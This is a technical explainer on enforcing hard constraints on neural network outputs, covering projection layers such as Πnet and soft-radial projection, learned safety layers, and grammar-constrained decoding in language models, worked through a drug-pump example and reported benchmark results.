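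If one more unit of either drug would help the patient equally, the gradient of the benefit is (1, 1). At the combined limit, the layer passes back (0.4, −0.2), so training moves towards more of the first drug and less of the second. This is the right direction because each unit of the second drug uses up twice as much of the limit as a unit of the first.

Engineers could also train the network without the layer and add it afterwards. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example why this can fail. The output y must not exceed x, and the objective has two local minima. The lower one is at x + 2, which is not permitted, and the other is at x − 2, which is the best permitted output. Projecting x + 2 gives x, which is permitted but worse than x − 2. On one of the paper's benchmarks, a network trained with a soft penalty and projected only at the end produced solutions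 about 2.2 percent worse than a conventional solver's. Training with the layer reduced the gap to 0.2 percent for about the same eight seconds of computation, and to 0.07 percent after 50 seconds. Both networks violated the constraints equally little because both used the projection in the end.

### How Πnet computes the projection

Πnet splits a difficult feasible set into two sets that are easy to project onto. For the two-drug pump, it would add an auxiliary number w for the combined dose. The equation w = y₁ + 2y₂ describes a plane, and the conditions y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and w ≤ 10 describe a box. Finding the nearest point on a plane takes a matrix multiplication, and finding the nearest point in a box takes only clipping. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm, an established method for such problems, combines the two by updating a working point v:

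1. Let p be the point on the plane nearest to v.
2. Reflect v through p to get 2p − v, move the dose part of the result towards the raw doses, and clip everything to the box. Call this point q.
3. Replace v by v + ω(q − p), where ω is a step size between 0 and 2.

Once p and q are equal, the point is both on the plane and in the box, and its dose part is the projection. With linear constraints, each additional correct digit takes roughly the same number of iterations.

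The backward pass could retrace every iteration, but that would take a lot of memory. Πnet uses implicit differentiation instead, which needs only the final point. Write one iteration as v ← Φ(v, z). At the end, v = Φ(v, z), and differentiating both sides with respect to z gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂v) · dv/dz = ∂Φ/∂z

This is a linear system for the unknown derivative dv/dz. For instance, if each iteration replaced a single number v with v/2 + z, v would settle at 2z. The equation is then (1 − 1/2) · dv/dz = 1, which gives the correct derivative of 2 regardless of the number of iterations. For large problems, the system may not have a unique solution. Grontas and colleagues solve it approximately with a limited number of steps, and in their tests the resulting gradients agreed closely with numerical estimates.

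The layer handles linear equalities and inequalities, bounds on single outputs, limits on the length of a vector, probabilities that must add up to 1, and combinations of these. The constraints may depend on the input, but the feasible set must be convex. That rules out collision avoidance, because the set of positions that avoid an obstacle has a hole where the obstacle is.

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimization problems with linear constraints and a non-convex objective. The small problems had 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones had ten times as many of each. Πnet solved the vast majority of test problems, where a solution counted as correct if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective was within 5 percent of the value found by IPOPT, a conventional solver. The table gives median times in seconds. JAXopt stands for a network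 that uses a general-purpose solver as its projection layer, and DC3 is an earlier method for constrained networks.

| Method | Small, one problem | Small, 1,024 problems | Large, one problem | Large, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 0.033 | 41.7 | 10.2 | 10,720 |
| JAXopt | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.058 | 19.4 |
| DC3 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| Πnet | 0.0056 | 0.013 | 0.0063 | 0.28 |

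DC3 was faster than Πnet, but on the large problems it violated the constraints too badly to be useful. IPOPT took roughly 1,024 times as long to solve 1,024 problems as to solve one, so it evidently solved them one at a time, while Πnet processed them in parallel on a graphics card. A network also has no speed advantage on easy problems. On single small problems with a convex objective, a conventional solver that reused earlier calculations took 0.0006 seconds and Πnet took 0.0055.

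### Outputs on the boundary and lost gradients

A nearest-point projection moves every forbidden raw output to the boundary of the feasible set. If the pump's raw doses for patients at level 4 are normally distributed with mean 11 and standard deviation 1, then 84 percent of these patients get exactly 10. A small change in any of their raw doses leaves the final dose at 10, so the gradient is zero. Even if the best dose was 8, these patients' data would not directly change the network's weights. Training can still correct the network through the other 16 percent, because the network uses the same weights for all patients.

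Bekele and D'Oria (2026), in *SLP-ProbHard*, show that when values are clipped at zero, the expected gradient through the clipping step equals 1 minus the probability of landing on the boundary. With two outputs, projecting onto an edge of the feasible set removes one direction of the gradient, and projecting onto a corner removes both. For instance, raw doses of (0, 10) are projected to the corner (0, 5), and a small change to the raw doses does not change the output.

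*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, by Schneider and Kuhn, proposes a layer that avoids this collapse. It requires an anchor u₀, a point strictly inside the feasible set. For a forbidden raw output z, let q(z) be the point where the line from u₀ to z crosses the boundary. For a permitted one, q(z) is z itself. The layer returns

u₀ + r(‖z − u₀‖²) · (q(z) − u₀)

where r increases with distance but always stays below 1. One choice in the paper is r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ). For the pump at level 4, with an anchor of 5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 4, the two layers compare as follows:

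| Raw dose | Nearest-point dose | Its derivative | Soft-radial dose | Its derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 7.17 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 9.55 | 0.135 |
| 400 | 10 | 0 | 9.9999 | 0.0000006 |

The soft-radial layer maps 11 and 400 to different points. Schneider and Kuhn prove that it never maps two different raw outputs to the same point, and that its Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, so the layer never completely removes any direction of the gradient. However, they acknowledge that gradients can become arbitrarily small far outside the feasible set, and in practice a derivative of 0.0000006 is hardly more useful for training than zero.

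The layer also changes permitted outputs, such as the 8 in the table, so it is unsuitable for adding to a network that is already trained. It can approach the boundary but not reach it, and the best dose often lies there. If training keeps raw doses within 20 units of the anchor, the highest dose the pump can give is about 9.96. When the feasible set depends on the input, the layer needs a new anchor for each input. For the pump this is the middle of the interval, but for other sets, finding an anchor can take considerable computation.

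Schneider and Kuhn tested several layers on choosing investments with a cap on each asset, measuring performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability. Their soft-radial layer reached 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the nearest-point projection and 0.60 for RAYEN, an existing layer that moves forbidden outputs along the line to an interior point until they meet the boundary. On allocating ride-sharing vehicles to city zones, the nearest-point projection met 72 percent of demand, while the soft-radial layer and RAYEN both met 84 percent. RAYEN, like the nearest-point projection, maps many raw outputs to one boundary point, so this alone cannot explain the projection's poor result. Πnet's small gaps to the conventional solver show that a network can train well through a nearest-point layer.

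### Nonlinear constraints

All of these layers rely on convex feasible sets. A nonlinear equality usually describes a curve or curved surface, which is not convex. DC3, which Donti and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early method for such constraints. The network predicts some of the outputs, and DC3 solves the equalities for the others. It then takes gradient steps that reduce violations of the inequalities while keeping the equalities satisfied. Min and Azizan note that these steps do not guarantee a feasible output in general, and that the result is sensitive to the number and size of the steps.

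They also give an example where the first stage fails. Suppose the outputs must satisfy x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1. At x = 1, y₂ drops out, so DC3 cannot compute it from y₁. At x = 0, y₁ drops out, so DC3 cannot compute it from y₂, and so no fixed choice of which output to predict works for both inputs.

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, repeat a linear projection instead. At the current output, their method replaces the curved constraint with its tangent, projects onto the tangent, and starts again from the new point. Suppose a robot arm of length 5 requires the position of its tip to satisfy y₁² + y₂² = 25, and the network proposes (6, 8). The corrections go like this:

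| Step | Output | y₁² + y₂² − 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 8) | 75 |
| 1 | (3.75, 5) | 14.06 |
| 2 | (3.075, 4.1) | 1.27 |
| 3 | (3.0009, 4.0012) | 0.015 |
| 4 | (3.0000, 4.0000) | 0.000002 |

If the network proposed (0, 0), there would be no tangent to project onto. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove convergence only for raw outputs that are close enough to a permitted point, and state that otherwise a violation may remain. Because each step starts from the previous result, the final point may not be the permitted point nearest to the raw output. The method turns each inequality into an equality by adding a variable.

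ENFORCE was tested on fitting an oscillating curve whose two coordinates obey a known equation. The average error was 0.34 percent for an ordinary network, 0.94 percent for one trained with a soft penalty, and 0.06 percent for ENFORCE. ENFORCE also satisfied the equation to within its tolerance of one millionth, and its corrections added 6 milliseconds per thousand predictions.

### Exact limits and solver tolerances

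Clipping and the formula for a single inequality are exact apart from rounding. Iterative layers stop after a finite number of steps, so their outputs can break a limit slightly. Πnet runs a preset number of iterations and returns the point p on the plane, so the equalities hold. But p may lie a little outside the box, and the combined dose could come out as 10.0005. ENFORCE stops when the remaining violation is below a tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. If it reaches the maximum first, it returns the last point even if the violation is still too large. It can also measure the violation as an average, which may hide one large violation among many small ones.

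A designer can allow for a known tolerance by tightening the limit. If the computed drug level can be off by 0.001, a limit of 11.999 keeps the true level at or below 12. This works only if the software checks that the solver reaches its tolerance and has a safe fallback for when it does not. For a patient at level 4, the fallback could be a dose of zero.

### What the layer guarantees

A projection layer guarantees that the output lies in C(x), exactly or within the solver's tolerance, for every input x and any network weights. This holds if C(x) is non-empty, the layer computes C(x) correctly from x, and the solver converges. The guarantee does not depend on the training data, so it also covers untrained networks and off-distribution inputs.

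A projection layer can return an output even when C(x) is empty. For a patient at level 30, the feasible set is empty because the formula 12 − x/2 gives a cap of −3. Software that first raises negative doses to 0 and then applies the cap would return −3, while software that applies the two limits in the opposite order would return 0, the best available dose. Neither would report that the constraint could not be met. Computing C(x) correctly also means excluding outputs that are permitted now but leave no permitted output later, as a shield does.

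A permitted output can still be a poor one, as with the pump that always gives 6 units. Even well-trained methods that satisfy the same constraint can differ in quality. Bekele and D'Oria compared two methods for making probabilistic forecasts that obey linear equations, and both satisfied the equations. Their own method, which generates only permitted values from the start, had the smaller average error, but the other, which projects a forecast distribution onto the permitted values, gave more reliable uncertainty ranges.

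One might also worry that the layer prevents a network from representing good solutions. Universal approximation theorems, the classical results on how closely large networks can match continuous functions over a bounded range of inputs, address this concern. For nearest-point projection onto convex sets, a short argument extends them to constrained networks. Let f be a continuous function whose values are always permitted, and let g be an ordinary network that is within δ of f everywhere. Projection never increases the distance between two points, and it leaves f(x) unchanged because f(x) is already permitted. Therefore

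‖P(g(x)) − f(x)‖ = ‖P(g(x)) − P(f(x))‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The projected network is at least as close to f as the original, and it never breaks the constraint. Min and Azizan prove a universal approximation theorem for HardNet-Aff, whose output need not be the nearest feasible point. Schneider and Kuhn prove one for the soft-radial layer with a fixed feasible set. Their theorem also covers functions that reach the boundary, because moving such a function slightly inwards changes it very little.

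These theorems show that some network with the layer comes close to any permitted target, but not that training will find that network, or that a network that fits the training data will do well on other inputs.

### When the constraint itself is learned

A projection layer needs a formula for the feasible set, which engineers often don't have. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn one from recorded data. Their examples include a data centre whose temperatures must stay below a threshold. For a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, they assume that an action a taken in state s leads to

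next c ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Dalal and colleagues train a small network to compute g, the sensitivity of the measurement c to each part of the action a. The training data are past transitions, which can come from any controller. Since the approximation of the next c is linear in a, the limit on the next c is a linear inequality, and the formula for the nearest point applies directly. They add this "safety layer" to the policy before reinforcement learning begins, so that it corrects even the policy's first random actions.

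The layer guarantees that each action meets the estimated constraint, but the action may violate the real constraint if the estimate is wrong. In the drug pump example, when the current level is 10, the true next level is 5 + u, where u is the dose. The approximation is 10 + g·u, which has no term for the drug that the body clears without any action. If the recorded doses are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the best-fitting value of g is 0.25. The layer requires 10 + 0.25u ≤ 12, so it permits doses of up to 8 units, and a dose of 8 brings the patient to 13, above the limit of 12. Adding a learned constant would fix this error, but an approximation fitted to data from ordinary patients could still underestimate the effect of a dose on someone with weak kidneys.

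The formula also assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time, and it corrects only for the one that requires the largest adjustment. For raw doses of (0, 10) in the two-drug example, it would return (−2, 6), which is forbidden. Dalal and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for an object that avoids walls, since usually only one wall is closest. They report no problems near corners.

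They tested the layer in simulations where an object had to stay within a bounded region. The sensitivity network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and the layer kept a small margin from the walls because a moving object cannot stop at once. They report that the policy never violated a constraint during training and learned faster than without the layer. This suggests that the estimates were good enough for those tasks. Proving that the constraints always hold would require a bound on the estimation error in every state the system can reach, and the layer would have to subtract that bound from the limit.

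## Constrained decoding: allowing only valid continuations

A projection layer corrects an output after the network has produced it, but a malformed database query has no obvious nearest valid query. Constrained decoding therefore acts while the model is writing. The decoder removes every token that could not lead to a valid text, and the model chooses from the rest. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) note in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that commercial services and open-source tools use constrained decoding widely because it is simple.

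### One generation step

A grammar is a set of rules defining which texts are valid, and a parser is a program that tracks a text's position within those rules. Suppose a language model writes the pump's dose as a whole number, one digit per token, followed by a token that ends the text. At a drug level of 4, the valid texts are the whole numbers from 0 to 10.

If the model has already written "1", the next step goes like this:

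1. The network reads the prompt and the text so far and outputs a logit for every token. Say these are 4.55 for "2", 1.39 for the end token, 0 for "0" and very low for everything else. Softmax would turn them into about 95, 4 and 1 percent.
2. The parser works out which tokens can still lead to a valid text. After "1", these are "0", which makes 10, and the end token, which leaves 1.
3. The mask sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity.
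4. Softmax gives the masked tokens probability zero and divides everything among the allowed ones in their original proportions. The end token gets 80 percent and "0" gets 20 percent.
5. The decoder draws a token from these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest one, which is called greedy decoding. It adds the token to the text, and the parser moves on.

Let p(v | u) be the model's probability of token v after the text u, and let α(u) be the allowed mass, the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens. The masked probability of an allowed token is then

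q(v | u) = p(v | u) / α(u)

In the example, α is 0.05.

The second step can take a lot of computation, because the parser has to check every token in the vocabulary. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that two grammars for the same set of texts always produce the same masks but can require very different amounts of work. For example, one grammar for the set of all texts made of the letters a and b adds one letter at a time, and needs a constant amount of work per token. Another grammar for the same set builds each text by joining two shorter ones. If an engine stores every possible way of parsing the text, the work per token with this second grammar grows with the square of the text's length, even though every token is always allowed.

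Li and colleagues avoid computing the whole mask by checking tokens one at a time, in a random order that favours likely tokens, and taking the first valid one. This method samples from the same distribution as masking, and the first token checked is usually valid.

### Why every finished text is valid

An unfinished text is completable if some continuation would make it valid. The mask allows an ordinary token only if the text remains completable afterwards, and it allows the end token only if the text is already valid. Generation starts with an empty text, which is completable as long as the grammar permits any text at all, and each ordinary token keeps it completable. Any text that reaches its end token is valid, because the mask allows that token only after a valid text.

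This proof, which *Attention Meets Reachability* also gives, does not use probabilities, so it holds for any network weights and any prompt. A hostile prompt can influence which valid text the model writes but cannot make it finish an invalid one. The completable texts correspond to the winning region of a shield, because the decoder never leaves the set of states from which it can still obey the rule.

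The proof doesn't cover texts that never reach the end token. Services usually cap the number of tokens, and a text that stops at the cap may lack its closing bracket. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a format for data records with named fields. On one task, 82.4 percent of the outputs of Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tested this way, parsed without a mask and 93.8 percent with one. A cap of 600 tokens on the reasoning probably explains most of the remaining failures.

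Generation can also continue forever. Li and colleagues point out that a rule for whole numbers can match digits indefinitely. The mask allows the text to stop after any digit, but a greedy decoder never stops if the model always gives another digit the highest probability. A length limit in the grammar, such as at most two digits for the pump, prevents this.

Grammars and language models also divide text into different units. A grammar's units are symbols such as brackets and keywords, while a token can be part of a keyword or contain several symbols. Li and colleagues generate video game scripts in pieces, each with its own pattern, and the single token "({" contains the end of one piece and the start of the next. If the engine checks only the first half of such a token, an invalid second half can get through, a flaw Li and colleagues report in an earlier method. If the engine rejects all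 such tokens, the output stays valid, but the model has to split the text into tokens in a way that was rare in its training data. Their solution, called token healing, accepts the part that fits, here "(", and requires the next token to begin with it. The model can then generate "({" again, and the engine checks the second half against the next pattern.

### Masking is different from conditioning

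One way to get valid text is to have the model repeatedly generate whole texts without constraints and keep the first valid one. This samples from the model's own distribution conditioned on validity, so the valid texts keep their original relative probabilities. Masking can produce the same texts, but with different probabilities.

In the pump example, suppose the model starts with "1" 60 percent of the time, "9" 30 percent and "8" 10 percent. The mask allows all three, because each can begin a valid dose. After "1", the model continues as in the example above, and after "8" or "9" it always ends the text.

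| Dose | Model without a mask | Masked | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 12% | 1% |
| 9 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 48% | 6% |

The model's most likely dose is 12, which the limit forbids. Conditioning redistributes the probability of 12 among all the valid doses, so 9 becomes the most likely. Masking still allows the first digit of 12, after which the only valid doses are 1 and 10. As a result, nearly half of the patients get a dose of 1, to which the model originally gave a low probability.

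Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in *The Parser Already Knows* with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 00000 and all sixteen strings that start with 1. The model picks each digit at random, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. Since 17 of them are valid, conditioning on validity gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Under a mask, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, because both can lead to a valid string. After a 0, the mask allows only further zeros. The string 00000 therefore gets probability 1/2, and each of the other valid strings gets 1/32.

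To correct this, the decoder has to consider how likely each token is to lead to a valid text. Let h(u) be the probability that the model, writing without a mask from the text u, will finish with a valid text. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned probability of the next token is

p(v | u, valid) = p(v | u) · h(uv) / h(u)

where uv is the text u followed by v. In the binary example, a string that starts with 0 is valid only if four more zeros follow, so h(0) = 1/16, while h(1) = 1. The two first digits get weights of 1/2 · 1/16 and 1/2 · 1, a ratio of 1 to 16, so the corrected probability of 0 is 1/17. For the pump, h is 0.05 after "1" and 1 after "8" or "9", which gives the last column of the table. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking gives the correct probabilities at a step exactly when h is the same for every allowed token.

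Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid completions, and their number grows exponentially with length. A field of 20 free letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ completions, all of which the network would have to score. Özgü and colleagues call the sum intractable. Generating whole texts and discarding the invalid ones avoids the sum, but takes 1/h attempts on average, where h is the value at the start of the text. That is about two attempts in the binary example, but a thousand for a model that writes one valid text in a thousand.

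Masking and conditioning permit exactly the same texts, so the soundness proof covers both and does not distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues state this limit for their decode-time grammars, whose guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". For the pump, the guarantee is that no dose exceeds 10, which holds whether the decoder usually gives 9 or usually gives 1.

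### Measuring the distortion

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a mask moves the model's probabilities at each step. Every allowed token has q/p = 1/α, so the divergence is

Σ q(v | u) log(q(v | u) / p(v | u)) = Σ q(v | u) log(1/α(u)) = log(1/α(u))

The last step holds because the masked probabilities add up to 1. If the mask removes nothing, α is 1 and the divergence is zero. After the "1" in the pump example, the divergence is log(20). For a whole text, the divergence is the expected sum of these terms over all steps, and Reddy and colleagues call it a projection tax.

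Masking is a kind of projection, because among all distributions over the allowed tokens, the masked one has the smallest divergence from the model's own. But taking the nearest distribution at every step does not give the nearest distribution over whole texts. In the binary example, each of the last four steps adds 1 bit of divergence after a 0 and nothing after a 1, so the total is 2 bits on average. Conditioning on validity gives a divergence of only log₂(32/17), or 0.91 bits, the least that any distribution over the valid strings can achieve.

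A low allowed mass also doesn't show where the decoder went wrong. At the first binary digit, the mask removes nothing, so the divergence from the model is zero, but this is the only step at which masking and conditioning differ. By the time the allowed mass falls, the decoder has already chosen the 0. The relevant quantity is how much h varies among the allowed tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* shows that the divergence of masking from conditioning at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. At the first digit, this bound is 4 bits and the actual divergence is 1.09 bits.

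### Learning which tokens lead to dead ends

In 2024, Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding, with a method called ASAp that estimates h from earlier samples. It first treats every unexplored continuation as valid, then lowers its estimates after each sample to account for the tokens the mask removed along the way. In the binary example, once ASAp has produced 00000, its estimate of h(0) falls to the correct value, 1/16, and the next sample starts with 0 with probability 1/17. But the first sample is as distorted as under ordinary masking, so ASAp does little for a user who wants a single answer.

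*AdapTrack* keeps similar records but uses them while it is still writing the text. Whenever it discovers a dead end, it recalculates the probability of each earlier choice and may go back and change it. Suppose it has started with 0 in the binary example. After it learns that the second digit cannot be 1, the correct probability of starting with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so it keeps the 0 with probability 2/3. As it explores further, it keeps the 0 with probabilities 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The overall probability of 00000 is

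1/2 · 2/3 · 3/5 · 5/9 · 9/17 = 1/17

The paper proves that the texts which the algorithm has explored keep the model's own proportions.

The paper also gives an example in which a developer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, needs a function for the rank of a matrix. The old name was matrix_rank, and the new one is linalg.matrix_rank. A language model gave the old name a probability of 57.44 percent, the new one 19.21 percent and the unrelated function matrix_power 0.20 percent. Masking ruled out the old name, but it allowed the token "matrix" because matrix_power also begins with it. Once the model had written "matrix_", the mask removed "rank", and matrix_power ended up with 57.70 percent. AdapTrack calculates that "matrix" should have a probability of 0.55 percent instead of 60.46 percent, so it keeps this token less than one percent of the time and otherwise goes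 back and tries another beginning.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that the code model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B got right on its first greedy attempt. It had to name the right function from the TensorFlow library in the first two rows, and write short programs that passed tests in the last row.

| Task | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 functions that the newer version lists under longer names | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
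| 1,000 real code files that use such functions | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval, general programming problems | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |

The first task was designed to provoke the problem, so the results on real files better show how much developers who use such functions would benefit. The gain is much smaller on ordinary programming problems.

Özgü and colleagues estimate h with a small model called SHIM, which they train in advance. For each grammar, they have the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record which ones are valid. SHIM learns to predict validity from the candidate token, the parser's position in the grammar, and how much of the current symbol the model has written. The decoder already tracks the last two. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by SHIM's estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since this only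 reweights allowed tokens, every finished text is still valid.

In tests with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for expressions about binary numbers, the version of SHIM based on logistic regression came closer than masking did to the conditioned distribution on 12. On average, it reduced the divergence by a factor of about four. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues suggest that SHIM is faster than masking because it avoids choices that force the model into long completions. SHIM also did better than masking on three of four database queries, but worse on the fourth, the only one that combined several tables.

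ASAp did worse than masking on most of the 14 grammars. Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, so the result shows how ASAp performs with limited sampling more than what it can eventually achieve. But drawing more samples can be slow. With the full grammar for one of the database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single sample.

### Making valid text more likely

Another way to reduce distortion is to change the model's probabilities before the mask applies, so that the mask removes less probability. Reddy and colleagues have the model first draft an answer freely, then write the final text under the mask with the draft in its prompt. In one example, the task was to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give the answer as a JSON record with a single field. The model was more likely to start with a word such as "Ok" than with the opening brace that JSON requires. Forced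 to start with the brace, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft in the prompt, it correctly answered 14.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, drafting raised the share of correct and valid answers from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for a one-billion-parameter model. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to the higher allowed mass. But the draft also lets the model work out the answer, which a record with only an answer field does not, so the lower distortion probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The method changes the model's preferences among valid texts by changing the prompt, whereas SHIM and AdapTrack try to reproduce the original model's preferences. It also requires writing two texts instead of one.

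*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model instead. During training, the model generates several texts for each input under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. A text scores well if it is likely given the input and the input is likely given the text. The second condition guards against generic texts, which can be very likely while containing little information about the input. Neither score needs correct answers from people. In tests with three tasks and Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, retraining improved the results of greedy masked decoding by 9.8 points on average. Generation takes no longer than before, but the developer has to train the model for each task.

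### The dispute over accuracy

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that language models reason worse when they have to answer in a strict format. The software company dottxt replied the same year that the comparisons were unfair. Reddy and colleagues cite losses of 10 to 30 percent from Tam's and other studies, and blame the way masking distorts the model's probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking itself does no harm as long as the prompt and the required format stay the same. Dividing by the allowed mass at every step gives any valid text y the masked probability

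q(y) = p(y) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T)

where α₁ to α_T are the allowed masses along the text. None of them exceeds 1, so masking never makes a valid text less likely. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to the final answer after a fixed piece of reasoning, and assume that the mask permits the correct answer. Most of their experiments use greedy decoding, for which a different argument works. If the text that the model would write without a mask is valid, the mask removes none of its tokens, and the decoder makes the same choices as before.

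This is compatible with the distortion in the pump example because the two arguments compare masking with different baselines. Suppose 9 is the right dose. The model gives it 30 percent of the time with or without a mask, so masking is no worse than using the model alone. Conditioning on validity would raise that to 70 percent, so masking is much worse than an ideal decoder.

In the experiments, the models either wrote everything in JSON, including their reasoning, or reasoned freely and gave only the answer in JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K for five of the nine models tested. The mask also required the answer to be a whole number.

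| Model | All in JSON, no mask | All in JSON, mask | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.7 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.8 |

Masking helped in every pair, but strict scoring accounts for part of the gain. Nguyen and colleagues marked correct answers wrong if they were not in the required format. For example, valid JSON was marked wrong if it was inside the markers that many models put around code. Almost none of Gemma2-9B's JSON parsed without a mask, so its score of zero doesn't measure its reasoning. Some of the other gains came from writing 28 instead of 28.00.

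Models that already produce valid JSON provide a cleaner test. When asked to join the last letters of eight names, Qwen3-4B always produced valid JSON without a mask, but it got only 15.3 percent right, compared with 22.4 percent when it reasoned freely. Masking cannot have caused this difference, because no mask was used. Adding a mask that enforced only the JSON format raised accuracy slightly, from 15.3 to 15.8 percent. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' view that the loss comes from asking the model to reason inside a format.

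A mask can also help by adding information its author has about the answer, such as its length. In an easier version of the task, with four names, Llama3-8B got 53.6 percent right when it reasoned freely. Enforcing the answer's format did not change the score, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0 percent. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya"; with the mask, it wrote "oyaa".

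Masks do harm when they exclude correct answers or good reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points. When they asked models to label film reviews as positive or negative but allowed only synonyms of those words, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. *AdapTrack* reports an unintended loss on a set of basic programming problems, where a mask that enforced type rules lowered StarCoder2 7B's success rate from 56.7 to 52.1 percent. With greedy decoding, the rate can fall only if the mask removes part of a correct program, and the paper attributes the drop to limitations of the type checker.

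Even the names of the fields can affect accuracy. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed only the name of the JSON field that holds the reasoning, from the neutral "steps" to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. The decoder forces the model to write the name, which then becomes part of the network's input. On GSM8K, the longer name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3 to 89.1 percent but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5 to 48.5 percent. When the prompt also used the longer name, the Llama model reached 68.5 percent, so the drop may have come from a mismatch between the prompt and the mask.

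All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their JSON formats were simple. For now, the evidence favours letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer to the format the prompt requests.

Masking can make some failures harder to notice, an effect that accuracy figures don't measure. If the pump's model writes 12 without a mask, a simple check can reject the dose and call a nurse. With the mask, the model usually writes 1 instead, which passes the check. Recording the allowed mass would reveal the problem, because the mass drops to 0.05 after the first digit.

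## What can be written down as a constraint

All four methods need the limit in a form a computer can evaluate. For the drug pump, this is a comparison of the dose with 12 − x/2. A constraint on form depends only on the output and on data the checking program already has, such as the patient's measured level. A constraint on meaning or consequences, such as "treat the right patient" or "give no help with fraud", depends on what the output refers to or causes.

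### A valid order for the wrong patient

Suppose a language model writes the pump's orders as records with a patient number, a drug and a dose. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the number has eight digits, that the drug is on the hospital's list and that the dose is a whole number from 0 to 10. A doctor asks for 9 units for a patient whose level is 4, but the model writes the number of another patient, whose level is 10. Every field is valid, but the second patient's level rises to 10/2 + 9 = 14.

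A constraint that looks up the level of the patient named in the record would catch this order, because it would set a cap of 7 and mask the 9. But if the doctor had asked for 6 units, the order would be within the cap for both patients, so the program would accept it. The hospital could also require the number to match the chart open on the doctor's screen, which works if the doctor has opened the right chart. Each addition gives the program another fact, which turns some of the meaning into form, and the guarantee then depends on that fact being correct. Where nobody can supply the fact, developers use learned scores, such as Safe RLHF's cost model, which can be wrong.

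### Banned words in a guessing game

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and the others try to guess it. The ban constrains the form of the description, but the aim is for somebody to guess the word. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight language models describe the words on 194 Italian cards. In one condition the prompt listed the banned words, and in two others a mask blocked them. The first mask was fixed in advance and removed every token that shared a beginning with a banned word or its stem. The second let the model finish each word, then went back if the word's stem matched an entry on the list of banned words. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that obeyed the rules.

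| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Mask fixed in advance | Mask applied word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

The masks removed almost all of the banned words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which neither the prompt nor the masks ruled out. When gpt-oss-20b did not reason first, it gave the answer away in 3.1 percent of descriptions with the prompt and in 17.5 percent with either mask. The mask fixed in advance also blocked too much. For one card, it blocked 2,171 tokens because a banned phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the".

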